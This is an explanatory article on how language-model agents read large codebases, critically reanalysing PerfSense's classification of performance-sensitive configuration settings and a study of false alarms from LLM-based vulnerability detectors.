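# How language-model agents misjudge large codebases: limited context, misread requirements, misjudged impact, and what prompt chaining changes

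## Background: reading a large program through a limited window

Apache Cassandra is a database with more than a hundred settings. One of them, `key_cache_size_in_mb`, determines how much memory the program reserves for one of its caches. Someone who runs Cassandra may want to know whether changing that number will make the database noticeably faster or slower. If it will, the setting is performance-sensitive. Many settings are not. An application's name, for example, generally has no effect on its speed.

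The dependable way to find out whether a database setting affects performance is a load test: run the database under heavy traffic, change the setting, run it again and compare. Because load tests are slow and settings interact, *Identifying Performance-Sensitive Configurations in Software Systems through Code Analysis with LLM Agents* (Wang, Kim and Chen, 2024) presents PerfSense, which uses a language model to read the source code and list settings worth testing. Other tools also answer questions about software by reading it, such as whether it has security flaws or what else a programmer must alter after changing one function. The evidence for an answer often sits in a few places in a repository (the complete source code and accompanying files of a project), which may run to millions of lines, more than any current model can take in at once.

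### Tokens, windows and agents

Language models process text as tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. For Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the question, any code supplied with it and the answer. Code outside the window can influence the answer only through what the model retains from its training.

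An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and using their results. Asked about the cache setting, an agent might begin with a text search for `key_cache_size_in_mb`. The search tool returns the lines that contain the name, with their file names, and the software running the agent adds these results to the window. The model might then call a tool to open one of the files or to search for a function that appeared in the results. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another tool call. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the session records of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both inspected a source file and then ran search commands such as `grep` to find the relevant functions.

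Codex and Claude Code are general agents, in which the model chooses its own next step. PerfSense is much closer to a fixed pipeline, in which the designers set the steps and their order in advance and the model carries out each one.

### How much fits

Li and colleagues scanned 24 projects and modules for security flaws. The largest was Keycloak, an open-source program that handles logins for other applications, at 6,033,855 lines. If a line of code averages 10 tokens, Keycloak comes to about 60 million tokens. Ten tokens is about 40 characters by Google's rule of thumb, and that seems a reasonable average for code, where many lines hold little more than a closing bracket.

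The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, with answers of up to 128,000. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra, currently the company's most capable model, and Google Cloud's *Long context* gives 1 million as the standard for Gemini. Not all of the window is available for code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which covers an earlier model with a window the same size as GPT-6.2 Astra's, lists an input limit of 922,000 tokens, which leaves 128,000 for output.

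Keycloak would therefore fill about 60 of today's largest windows. Even with half the assumed tokens per line, it would fill about 30. PerfSense used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, whose window held only 16,385 tokens, or about 1,600 lines. Keycloak would have filled that window nearly 3,700 times.

Most software is smaller than Keycloak, and larger windows can now hold some of it whole. Seven of the 24 projects and modules have fewer than 100,000 lines and would fit in a window of 1 million tokens. None would have fit in the GPT-3.5 window, though the smallest, a Linux driver directory of 1,715 lines, would have come close. Jenkins, a widely used tool for building and testing software, has about 300,000 lines and would need three 1-million-token windows.

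The window limits how much a model can take in at one time, but not over a whole run, because a tool can call the model thousands of times on different pieces of code. In the most expensive case that Li and colleagues measured, a detector using Claude Sonnet 3.5 took in about 225 million tokens on a single project, at a cost of $1,247.66. Prices have changed since, but one complete pass through Keycloak with Claude Fable 5.2 would still cost about $480 at Anthropic's list price of $8 per million input tokens. Even a complete pass may not answer a question about the code, because the line that reads a setting and the line where its value has an effect may be in files far apart. The model needs both in the window together, or at least an accurate note of one while it reads the other.

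### Choosing what to read

Tool builders have several ways to get the right few hundred lines into the window. The code below, simplified from an example Wang and colleagues use, can illustrate three of them.

```java
// Reads the setting.
static long getKeyCacheSizeInMB() {
    return conf.key_cache_size_in_mb;
}

// Uses the value to build the cache.
static AutoSavingCache initKeyCache() {
    long capacity = getKeyCacheSizeInMB() * 1024 * 1024;
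    kc = CaffeineCache.create(capacity);
    ...
}
```

A call graph is a map of which functions in a program call which others. Here `initKeyCache` calls `getKeyCacheSizeInMB` and `CaffeineCache.create`, so the graph has an arrow from `initKeyCache` to each of them. Ordinary program-analysis software can draw this graph without running the program or using a language model. The graph is useful because the function that reads a setting often doesn't show what the setting is for. `getKeyCacheSizeInMB` only returns a number, but its caller turns that number into an amount of memory and passes it to a function that creates a cache. PerfSense finds the function that accesses the setting directly, then traverses the graph to collect the functions connected to it, either by a direct call or through other functions.

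Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant text and placing it in the model's prompt before the model answers. For the cache setting, that text might be the two functions above plus the sentence about the setting in Cassandra's official documentation. Together they take up perhaps 150 tokens, and even the GPT-3.5 window could hold a hundred times that. RAG can use any search method, such as matching keywords, comparing meaning or, as in PerfSense, following a call graph. The search can miss relevant text, and the model then has to answer without it.

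Prompt chaining splits a task into successive prompts, each using the answers to earlier ones. The first prompt might contain `initKeyCache` and questions about what the function does, how often it is likely to run and whether it could affect memory or running time. The next contains the code, the model's answer and a question about whether anything remains unclear. If the model names `create`, the system fetches the source of `create`, has the model describe it, and stores the description. Only the last prompt includes the question of whether the setting is performance-sensitive, along with the code and the accumulated notes. Chaining and retrieval often work together in this way, with the answer to one prompt determining what the system retrieves for the next.

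### Two meanings of "impact"

Researchers use "impact" to mean two different things, and the same few lines of Java can illustrate both. Performance impact is the effect of code, or of a setting's value, on speed and resource use. For example, increasing the size of a database's key cache takes more memory and may save some disk reads, even though the program's code stays the same.

Change impact is the other code that a modification affects. Suppose a programmer rewrites `getKeyCacheSizeInMB` to return bytes instead of megabytes. Unless `initKeyCache` is changed too, it will still multiply the result by 1,024 twice and request a cache about a million times too large. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, give the example of a function that returns sorted data. If a programmer changes the sorting criterion, callers that relied on the old order may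 need changes too. They call the original edit the "seed" and the code that must change as a result "impacted". To build a test set, they manually sorted 1,931 changed pieces of code from 22 Java projects into seed, impacted and unrelated.

Change impact and performance impact require different evidence. A call graph helps find change impact because the callers of an altered function are the obvious candidates, although some affected code has no structural link to the change. For performance impact, the graph shows only where to look, not how often a function runs or how much work it does each time. Change impact analysis produces a list of code locations, while performance impact analysis gives a yes or no for each setting.

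### Scoring the answers

To score an agent, researchers need ground truth, the labels they treat as correct. For settings these come from load tests; for security flaws, from vulnerabilities that people have already found and confirmed. Comparing a yes-or-no answer with its label gives one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a performance-sensitive setting that the agent reports as such, and a false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a harmless setting that it reports all the same. If the agent passes over a sensitive setting, that is a false negative (FN), or missed case. A true negative (TN) is a harmless setting that it correctly leaves alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

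- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all answers that are right
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported cases that are real
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the agent finds
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single score that is high only when both of its ingredients are high
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that the agent wrongly reports
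- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all examined items that are real cases

In an invented program with 100 settings, 30 are performance-sensitive, so the base rate is 30%. The table shows the scores for four ways of answering.

| Way of answering | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced agent, reports 40 settings | 24 | 16 | 6 | 54 | 78% | 60% | 80% | 69% | 23% |
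| Cautious agent, reports 10 settings | 9 | 1 | 21 | 69 | 78% | 90% | 30% | 45% | 1% |
| "Yes" every time | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| "No" every time | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two agents have the same accuracy, although one misses 6 sensitive settings and the other misses 21. A procedure that never finds a sensitive setting still gets 70% accuracy. Answering "yes" every time gets a slightly higher F1 than the cautious agent, but an engineer with time for only ten load tests would surely prefer the cautious agent's list, because nine of its ten settings really are sensitive.

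The third row describes answering "yes" every time, which a language model can easily do. Every sensitive setting becomes a true positive, so recall is perfect, but every harmless setting becomes a false positive, so precision equals the base rate, the share of all settings that are sensitive. Random guessing does no better on precision, because flipping a coin for each setting reports about half of the sensitive settings and about half of the harmless ones. A precision figure therefore means little until one knows what guessing would have scored. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, 76 of Cassandra's 133 settings are performance-sensitive, so always answering "yes" gives a precision of 57%. For DConverter, a small image-conversion program with 5 sensitive settings out of 23, it gives 22%.

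The base rate matters just as much for an agent that has real skill. Writing b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

The balanced agent in the table has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. If those rates held in a program where only 5% of the settings were sensitive, its precision would fall from 60% to about 16%, and five in six of its reports would be false alarms. Searches for security flaws tend to have this problem because nearly all the code they cover is harmless.

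Some of these measures can't be calculated in practice. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a live project, so Li and colleagues could calculate recall only on a separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities. On the live projects, they checked samples of the tools' warnings and reported the false discovery rate, which is the share of those warnings that were wrong. This rate equals one minus precision and is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of all harmless cases that a tool wrongly flags. Harmless cases have no obvious count in a search through millions of lines.

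## PerfSense: an agent that classifies configuration settings

PerfSense takes one setting at a time and labels it either performance-sensitive or insensitive. Wang and colleagues published it in June 2024 to shorten the list of settings that performance engineers have to load-test. They modelled it on a conversation between a developer, who knows the code, and a performance engineer, who knows what makes programs slow. The language model GPT-3.5 plays both parts. Some prompts open by telling it that it is a developer, a role called DevAgent, and others that it is a performance expert, a role called PerfAgent. PerfAgent alone decides the label, but it must rely on DevAgent to fetch code and documentation.

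### One setting, step by step

Cassandra's `key_cache_size_in_mb` is the example that Wang and colleagues use for a performance-sensitive setting. PerfSense handles it in five steps.

1. Program-analysis software follows Cassandra's call graph from `getKeyCacheSizeInMB`, which reads the setting, to its caller `initKeyCache`. If the project's website describes the setting, DevAgent retrieves the description too.
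2. DevAgent receives the code of `initKeyCache` and the description, and writes a short review of the setting's purpose there, how often the code is likely to run and what it might cost in memory or time.
3. PerfAgent receives the code and the review. Its prompt asks whether this is enough for a performance analysis and, if not, which method it needs to see, in this case `create`.
4. DevAgent fetches and reviews `create`, and PerfSense stores the result. PerfAgent can then ask for another method, one per request.
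5. When PerfAgent asks for nothing more, a final prompt adds some background on performance-sensitive settings and performance-related operations to the code and the stored notes. PerfAgent replies with one of the two labels.

Within this fixed pipeline, the model can choose which methods to look up and when to stop, but it can't search the repository for anything else or run the program. Prompts stay small because they include only the methods PerfAgent requests, not every method that the call graph connects to the setting. In a large database, including all of those methods could easily overflow GPT-3.5's context window. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of this process, recall fell on most of the programs they tested.

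In step 2, DevAgent has to estimate from text how often an operation runs, because PerfSense never executes Cassandra. Source code only partly shows this. For example, `initKeyCache` presumably runs once, when the database starts, but the cache it creates stays in use as long as the database is running. A model that considered only how often the function runs could wrongly conclude that the setting hardly matters.

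The result also depends on what DevAgent retrieves. Wang and colleagues' sample prompt for the key cache instead describes memtable memory, a different part of Cassandra that holds recent writes. This may just be a mistake made in preparing the figure. But if the same mismatch occurred in a real run, every later step would use a wrong description of what the setting does.

### Seven programs and their labels

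Wang and colleagues tested PerfSense on seven open-source Java programs with 227 settings in total, 118 of them performance-sensitive. Cassandra has 133 of the settings. The other six programs, which have between 6 and 23 each, are the databases H2 and Prevayler, the image tools Batik and DConverter, the rendering engine Sunflow and the password-hashing program Catena.

PerfSense used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and 0.3 is fairly low. Some variation remains, so the researchers ran everything five times and averaged the scores. They also kept the names of the programs out of the prompts, because GPT-3.5 had probably seen these open-source projects during training. The researchers wanted it to analyse the code instead of recalling what people had written about Cassandra, for example. This can only have been partly effective,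 since a setting name like `key_cache_size_in_mb` is recognisable too.

The labels came from an earlier paper, *DiagConfig* (2023), in which Chen, Chen and colleagues presented a tool that traces a slowdown to the setting responsible for it. For that work, they altered settings by hand and measured the change in throughput, the amount of work a program completes in a given time. They labeled a setting "performance-sensitive" if it changed throughput enough.

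The usual threshold for calling a setting sensitive is a 5% difference in performance. *The Same Only Different* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2025) cites DiagConfig as a precedent for this threshold. In its version of the test, one setting is given two different values while all the others stay at their defaults, and the same workload is run each time. The setting is sensitive if average performance differs by more than 5% under any of three or four workloads. Covering 1,694 settings in ten systems took more than 17,000 tests and 1,500 hours of processor time, which makes reading the code instead an appealing alternative.

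Labels measured by changing one setting at a time have known weaknesses. They miss settings that matter only in combination, and a setting that looks harmless under the chosen workloads may matter under another. Still, a test of a code-reading tool needs labels that don't depend on how the code reads, and measured labels meet that requirement.

Wang and colleagues weakened that independence somewhat by adjusting some of the DiagConfig labels after examining the source code and official documents. PerfSense also reads code and documentation, so a label changed on that basis is more likely to agree with PerfSense than a label from a load test, though the changes may well have corrected real mistakes. They don't report how many labels they changed or in which direction.

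### Results against ChatGPT and DiagConfig

The first comparison is with plain ChatGPT, by which Wang and colleagues mean the same GPT-3.5 model without the agents. It received the name of the program, the name of the setting and a definition of "performance-sensitive", but no code. Averaged over the seven programs, the scores were:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerfSense | 64.77% | 61.47% | 83.95% |
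| ChatGPT | 50.36% | 49.58% | 93.46% |

ChatGPT classified nearly every setting as sensitive. Its average accuracy was almost exactly the 50.8% that answering "yes" every time would give, and it fell to 27% on DConverter, where few settings are sensitive. PerfSense's 14-point lead therefore shows that the agents and the retrieved code made GPT-3.5 somewhat less prone to answering "yes". The lead is weaker evidence of how well PerfSense tells settings apart, because a baseline that hardly ever answers "no" is easy to beat.

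Two of the published figures can't be right, though neither error changes the overall findings. PerfSense's recall on Prevayler appears as 95.50% in one place and 92.50% in another. Only 92.50% is possible with 8 sensitive settings and five runs (37 correct answers out of 40), and it lowers the average recall to 83.5%. ChatGPT's reported scores on H2 are 100% recall and 50.46% precision, but 11 of the 20 settings are sensitive, so finding all 11 gives a precision of at least 55%. The scores would fit a list of 22 settings.

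Later models can infer more from a setting's name alone. For *Prompting for Performance* (2025), Spieker, Matricon and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick to rank the options of x264, a video encoder, by their effect on the bitrate of the encoded video. Each model got the same prompt 20 times, without source code. The top five options were fairly consistent, while the rest of the rankings looked more random. When measured, the option that most models ranked first did have the largest effect, but the next two came in the opposite order from the one most models gave. Ranking the options of one famous program is easier than labelling all the settings of seven, some of them obscure. It's therefore hard to say how these models would have done on the task ChatGPT was given, though they probably wouldn't have answered "yes" for nearly every setting.

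The second comparison is with DiagConfig, which doesn't use a language model. It uses taint analysis, which marks a value where it enters a program and tracks every place it can reach. This shows which performance-related operations, such as allocating memory or writing to disk, depend on a setting's value. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts whether the setting is sensitive. Wang and colleagues trained the forest on labeled settings from the other programs and applied it to Cassandra, so they have a DiagConfig score only for Cassandra.

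The summary of the PerfSense paper compares 64.77% accuracy for PerfSense with 61.75% for DiagConfig, but the first figure is an average over seven programs and the second is for Cassandra alone. On Cassandra, PerfSense scored 64.01%, a lead of 2.3 percentage points, or 3 settings out of 133.

The published precision and recall let us estimate how each tool classified Cassandra's 133 settings. For PerfSense, the counts are averages over the five runs.

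| | Settings reported | Really sensitive | False alarms | Missed | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerfSense | 97 | 63 | 34 | 13 | 23 |
| DiagConfig | 33 | 29 | 4 | 47 | 53 |
| "Yes" every time | 133 | 76 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

The tools have nearly the same accuracy but would suit different people. DiagConfig's list is better for someone with time for only 30 load tests. PerfSense is better for someone who wants to find most of the sensitive settings, but they would have to test 97 settings to find 63, only 36 fewer tests than testing everything. Wang and colleagues wanted high recall because they see the output as an initial list for engineers to investigate. They also tried a stricter version that reported only settings with a severe impact, which gave much higher precision but much lower recall.

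DiagConfig's low recall may be partly due to technical problems, since Wang and colleagues attribute it to settings for which they had trouble obtaining a taint analysis result. Chen and colleagues had reported that DiagConfig produced few false positives, 5 compared with 41 for a tool that reads documentation, which matches the Cassandra result. When Liang and colleagues tried DiagConfig on Java systems that were not in its training data, its precision was again higher than its recall, but only slightly. Its F1 was far below 0.7, which they treat as the minimum for practical use.

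PerfSense clears that level on Cassandra with an F1 of about 0.72. So does answering "yes" every time, with 0.73.

PerfSense is, however, more convenient than DiagConfig. It needs no labelled settings from other programs, and it processed all of Cassandra in less than 50 minutes, or about 23 seconds per setting. DiagConfig's taint analysis can take tens of hours on a program that size, and someone also has to run the performance tests that supply its training labels.

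### PerfSense against a constant answer

Any classifier should be at least as accurate as the better constant answer, "yes" every time or "no" every time, since giving that answer requires no knowledge of individual settings. Wang and colleagues don't report this accuracy, but it follows from their counts. The last column below is PerfSense's accuracy minus that of the better constant answer, in percentage points.

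| Program | Settings | Sensitive | Always "yes" | Always "no" | PerfSense | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 133 | 76 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 64.0% | +6.9 |
| DConverter | 23 | 5 | 21.7% | 78.3% | 66.1% | −12.2 |
| Prevayler | 12 | 8 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 75.0% | +8.3 |
| Batik | 21 | 8 | 38.1% | 61.9% | 72.4% | +10.5 |
| Catena | 12 | 6 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | −3.3 |
| Sunflow | 6 | 4 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 53.3% | −13.4 |
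| H2 | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 76.0% | +21.0 |

PerfSense does better on four of the seven programs. The average of the better constant answers is

(57.1 + 78.3 + 66.7 + 61.9 + 50.0 + 66.7 + 55.0) / 7 ≈ 62.2%,

against 64.8% for PerfSense. H2 accounts for the whole of that lead. Without it, PerfSense averages 62.9% and the constant answers 63.4%. Giving every setting equal weight, instead of every program, is kinder to PerfSense: it gets about 65% of the 227 settings right, and the constant answers get 60%.

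This comparison is demanding in one respect, because picking the better constant answer requires knowing whether most of a program's settings are sensitive, and a person who needs PerfSense usually doesn't know that. Choosing either "yes" or "no" in advance for all seven programs would average about 50%, and PerfSense scores well above that.

Accuracy is also misleading on DConverter. PerfSense scores 12 points lower than answering "no" for every setting, but it is clearly more useful. In every run, the roughly 13 settings it flagged included all 5 sensitive ones, whereas always answering "no" finds none.

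That explanation does not apply to the results for Sunflow and Catena. Sunflow has two harmless settings, and PerfSense reported both as sensitive in all five runs, while missing some of the sensitive ones. On Catena, 28 of its 30 answers about harmless settings over the five runs were wrong. Much like ChatGPT, it classified almost every setting in these two programs as sensitive, and the few times it classified one as harmless, it was wrong more often than right.

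### How much the test can establish

In a program with 6 settings, a single answer changes the score by 17 percentage points. In a program with 12, it changes the score by 8 points, which is PerfSense's entire lead on Prevayler. The deficits on Sunflow and Catena are each smaller than the effect of one setting. Differences this small can't show that PerfSense works better on one kind of program than another, such as databases rather than rendering engines.

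Repeating the test five times doesn't help with this, because all five runs on Sunflow cover the same 6 settings. The repetitions measure how much GPT-3.5's answers vary between runs, and Wang and colleagues found that they varied little. If the model misclassifies a setting once, it will probably do so every time.

Cassandra has enough settings for a more informative comparison. PerfSense's answers there differ from a constant "yes" only on the roughly 36 settings it calls insensitive, of which it gets about 23 right and 13 wrong. Tossing a fair coin 36 times gives a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time, so the evidence that PerfSense is more accurate than a constant "yes" is suggestive at best. The evidence that it has some ability to distinguish sensitive from insensitive settings is stronger. A random selection of 36 Cassandra settings would contain about 15 insensitive ones,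 and the chance of getting 23 or more is below 1%.

It's less clear whether that ability would be of much use elsewhere, because an unusually high share of the 227 settings in this data, 52%, are sensitive. In the ten systems that Liang and colleagues measured, the share was 21%, and for HBase, a distributed NoSQL database like Cassandra, it was 15%. The two studies may have selected settings differently or used different workloads. If PerfSense kept its Cassandra recall of 82% and false-alarm rate of 60% in systems where 21% of settings are sensitive, its precision would be about 26%. Its accuracy would be about 49%, compared with 79% for labeling every setting as not sensitive.

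GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, and Wang and colleagues note that PerfSense could run on a different one. Results from a related system, *LLM4Perf* (Wang, Li and Ding, 2025), give some reason to expect that a stronger model would do better. *LLM4Perf* uses language models to decide which combinations of settings to measure. Stronger models helped in the parts of the system that require more reasoning, but smaller models did about as well in the simpler parts.

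LLM4Perf also suggests a better way to test a list of settings than comparing it with labels, which is to check whether the list improves performance predictions. A model first read the documentation and discarded settings that seemed irrelevant to performance. The researchers then measured whether this helped existing methods predict a program's speed or memory use under settings not yet tried. Predictions improved in 410 of 448 comparisons across four programs. Misclassifying a few settings does little harm in such a test if they have small effects, whereas every error counts equally when answers are scored as right or wrong.

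Some evidence also suggests that choosing which database settings to tune should start from the code. SysInsight, the tool presented in *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026), finds the functions that are slowing a database down and uses static code analysis to identify the settings connected to them. This led to better database performance than prompting a language model to pick the important settings from a list. PerfSense instead starts from the setting and traces it to the code, without measurements of which functions are slow.

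## Sorting the errors, and deciding what counts as one

PerfSense mislabels about one setting in three. To find out why, Wang and colleagues read 362 of its wrong answers and sorted them by cause. A list of causes is potentially more useful to a developer than an accuracy score, which doesn't show whether an agent needs more code, a clearer question or a better model. But making the list requires deciding why the model gave each answer and whether the answer was really wrong, and more than half of the 362 are at least open to debate on the second point.

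### Five reasons for 362 errors

Wang and colleagues drew up categories from a random 20% of the errors, or about 72, after reading the messages the two agents had exchanged, the source code and any documentation they could find. They then applied these categories to the remaining 80% and needed no new ones. The table gives the share of errors in each category and the example they chose for it.

| Reason | Share | Example | PerfSense's answer | Label |
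|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence of performance sensitivity | 54.1% | `column_index_cache_size_in_kb` (Cassandra) | sensitive | insensitive |
| Misunderstood requirements | 26.8% | `_prevalenceDirectory` (Prevayler) | sensitive | insensitive |
| Misread performance impact | 10.0% | `BACKGROUND_COLOR` (Batik) | insensitive | sensitive |
| Performance-related keywords | 8.0% | `gc_log_threshold_in_ms` (Cassandra) | sensitive | insensitive |
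| Hallucination | 1.1% | `hinted_handoff_enabled` (Cassandra) | insensitive | sensitive |

The hallucination is the easiest error to recognise. `hinted_handoff_enabled` lets a group of Cassandra servers keep up the same number of writes when some of them are down, but GPT-3.5 said it related to the names of applications. This mistake may have come from the prompt. The paper uses an application's name as its example of a performance-insensitive setting, and PerfSense's last prompt contains background on performance-sensitive settings, which could have included that example.

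In the keyword example, "gc" stands for garbage collection, the process that reclaims memory a Java program no longer needs. Garbage collection can slow a program down, so discussions of performance often mention it. But this setting only controls what Cassandra logs about garbage collection, which has no noticeable effect on speed.

`BACKGROUND_COLOR` sets the background colour of the images that Batik draws. Its label is "sensitive" because, according to Wang and colleagues, different colours can affect rendering performance. Many programmers would probably have mislabelled it too.

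The example of a misunderstood requirement is less clear-cut. `_prevalenceDirectory` is the directory where Prevayler reads and writes its files, and PerfSense assumed that its location would affect performance. Wang and colleagues consider this a confusion of storage with performance. Yet *cassandra.yaml file configuration*, the Apache Cassandra database's guide to its settings, recommends that anyone using magnetic hard disks keep the commit log on a separate disk from the data. A test that moved Prevayler's directory to a slower disk could likewise show a difference in performance, though one that moved it to another folder on the same disk presumably would not. PerfSense may therefore have made a different assumption about the test rather than misunderstood what "performance-sensitive" means.

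The categories also overlap. The garbage-collection error could also count as a misread performance impact, since PerfSense overestimated the effect of a logging threshold. Wang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading, but to show that the letters "gc" were responsible, someone would have to rename the setting and run PerfSense again. They don't report how many people sorted the errors or how often they agreed, so it's hard to tell how much each category's share depends on who did the sorting.

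### Counting the same setting more than once

The seven programs have 227 settings in total, so the 362 errors can't all be about different settings. PerfSense's accuracy figures imply about 78 wrong answers per run, or 392 over the five runs, so the 362 must be most of the errors pooled from all five runs. Because GPT-3.5's answers varied little between runs, many settings probably appear four or five times.

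The hallucination category, for example, contains just 4 errors. They could all be the same mistake about `hinted_handoff_enabled`, repeated in four runs.

Pooling also makes it less impressive that the remaining 80% of errors needed no new category. If PerfSense got a setting wrong in all five runs, the chance that at least one of those errors was in the 20% sample is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

About two-thirds of such settings would therefore have helped shape the categories before Wang and colleagues tried them on the rest. A better test would have held back some settings entirely, or a whole program. Cassandra alone accounts for about 61% of the wrong answers, so the shares mostly describe how GPT-3.5 misjudged one database.

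### When the label may be the problem

The largest category is the hardest to interpret. Its example is the setting `column_index_cache_size_in_kb`, which concerns the index that Cassandra uses to find rows within a partition (a group of rows stored together). PerfSense answered that a higher value might improve performance by reducing disk reads. Wang and colleagues read the source code and judged this explanation valid, but they found no evidence that the setting was performance-sensitive, and its label was "insensitive".

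Cassandra's documentation supports PerfSense's explanation. If an index is larger than this setting allows, Cassandra keeps only basic information about the partition in memory and reads the index entries from disk. According to a Cassandra bug report, fetching the entries then takes much more work because the database goes back to the disk every time.

The label could still be correct for the load test behind it. By default, the limit is 2 KiB and Cassandra creates one index entry for roughly every 64 KiB of rows. Only a partition much larger than 64 KiB would have enough entries to exceed the limit. If the test used small partitions, changing the setting would have had no effect. PerfSense was asked whether the setting affects performance but wasn't given a workload, so both answers are defensible.

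Some errors in the "no clear evidence" category must be of the opposite kind, where the label is "sensitive" and PerfSense classified the setting as insensitive. Going by the published recall figures, about 27% of PerfSense's wrong answers were missed sensitive settings. The categories for misunderstood requirements and keywords contain only false alarms, as Wang and colleagues describe them. Misread impact and hallucination together make up 11% of the errors, so even if all of those were missed settings, another 16% or so would have to come from the "no clear evidence" category, assuming the 362 errors are typical of the full set. These are presumably settings that changed throughput in a load test although nobody could see why from the code. I would trust the label here, because load tests are meant to find effects that reading the code doesn't reveal.

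If every label in the category were wrong, PerfSense's accuracy over the 227 settings would rise from about 65% to 84%. That is an upper limit rather than a realistic estimate. Wang and colleagues sorted only the answers that disagreed with the labels. Some of the other answers may have matched wrong labels, and correcting those labels would lower the score.

Leaving the category out changes which cause looks most important. Misunderstood requirements make up about 58% of the remaining errors, misread impact 22%, keywords 17% and hallucination 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that misunderstood requirements are the key reason for misclassification, which is true only when the category is excluded.

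Running more measurements doesn't fully solve the problem, because measured results can change with the hardware. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 740 tasks in which an agent has to make existing code faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, a human-approved change that is supposed to speed the code up. The researchers reran these patches on four common types of Google Cloud machine and checked whether they still met each benchmark's own rules:

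| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch valid in every rerun |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 (83%) |
| GSO | 102 | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 (8%) |

SWE-Perf did worst because many of its patches barely change the running time, so a small difference between machines can decide whether they pass. Labels for settings have the same weakness near the threshold. With a 5% threshold, a setting that changes throughput by 4% on one machine and 6% on another gets a different label on each.

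### A more detailed scheme for false alarms

Li and colleagues first published their study of security tools in January 2026 and have since revised it. They compared eleven tools: five specialised detectors that combine a language model with a fixed analysis procedure, the general agents Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), and four traditional analysers that don't use a language model. They ran each specialised detector both with the model its creators had used and with GPT-5.4. The tools searched for eight types of flaw, including memory leaks and openings that let an attacker run commands.

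To study false alarms, the researchers took up to 300 warnings from each tool on each of the 24 live projects and modules, 6,442 in all. Codex compared every warning with the project's code and classified 5,896 as false.

This meant that Codex judged its own warnings as well as the other tools', but the researchers' checks make that less of a problem. For each tool and project, they checked up to five warnings that Codex had judged real and up to five that it had judged false. Codex had reported only 44 warnings, spread thinly enough over the projects that this rule would have covered all of them. Across all the tools, Codex's verdicts were right in 94% of the 621 cases checked.

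The categories came from people. Two of the researchers read 355 reports, which took more than 150 hours, or about 25 minutes per report. They drew up a list of causes, assigned a main cause to each false alarm independently and then settled their disagreements. The list has eight specific causes in four families:

- **A. Limited context and data flow.** The tool doesn't follow the code far enough, or it follows a path that the program can never take.
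- **B. Misidentified program points.** The tool treats a harmless place in the code as relevant to a flaw, for example as a place where memory is allocated.
- **C. Prompt misalignment.** The tool departs from its instructions or from the definition of the flaw it is looking for.
- **D. Misread code semantics.** The tool overlooks a check or cleanup step that makes the code safe, or misunderstands a feature of the programming language.

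A false alarm from Claude Code illustrates truncated context, one of the causes in family A. Claude Code reported a memory leak in `create_cache`, which allocates memory for a pool and can then fail and return early without releasing it, so the function seems to leak when read alone. But when it fails, its caller, `zs_create_pool`, calls `zs_destroy_pool`, which eventually releases the memory. Claude Code missed this cleanup because it was in other functions.

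For family B, Li and colleagues give the example of a variable named `new`. In C++, `new` is a reserved word that allocates memory, but in C it can be an ordinary variable name. The model treated the variable as a pointer to newly allocated memory and warned that the program could crash if the pointer was empty. It never corrected this mistake, so the rest of its analysis was about a danger that didn't exist.

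Wang and colleagues might have put this error under keywords, since a familiar word seems to have misled the model. Li and colleagues instead classify it by which step of the analysis failed. The same error can fit both descriptions, which is one reason the two studies' percentages can't be compared directly.

### What the 5,896 labels count

Codex sorted all 5,896 false alarms into the categories. It could propose a new cause if none fitted, but after reviewing its labels the researchers decided that the list needed no additions. They also checked 425 of the labels by hand and found 87.76% of them correct. This sample took up to five cases for every combination of tool, cause and language, so it overrepresented rare combinations. Weighting the sample to match the full set gives an estimated accuracy of 92.52%.

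Even at that rate, about 440 labels are wrong. That is more than the total for any of the five rarest causes, so the counts for the small categories are only rough estimates.

Li and colleagues publish the counts for each tool. Adding them up by type of tool gives:

| Family | Specialised detectors | General agents | Traditional analysers | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Limited context and data flow | 481 (12%) | 37 (33%) | 744 (39%) | 1,262 (21%) |
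| B. Misidentified program points | 2,962 (76%) | 46 (41%) | 726 (38%) | 3,734 (63%) |
| C. Prompt misalignment | 3 (<1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 | 4 (<1%) |
| D. Misread code semantics | 450 (12%) | 28 (25%) | 418 (22%) | 896 (15%) |
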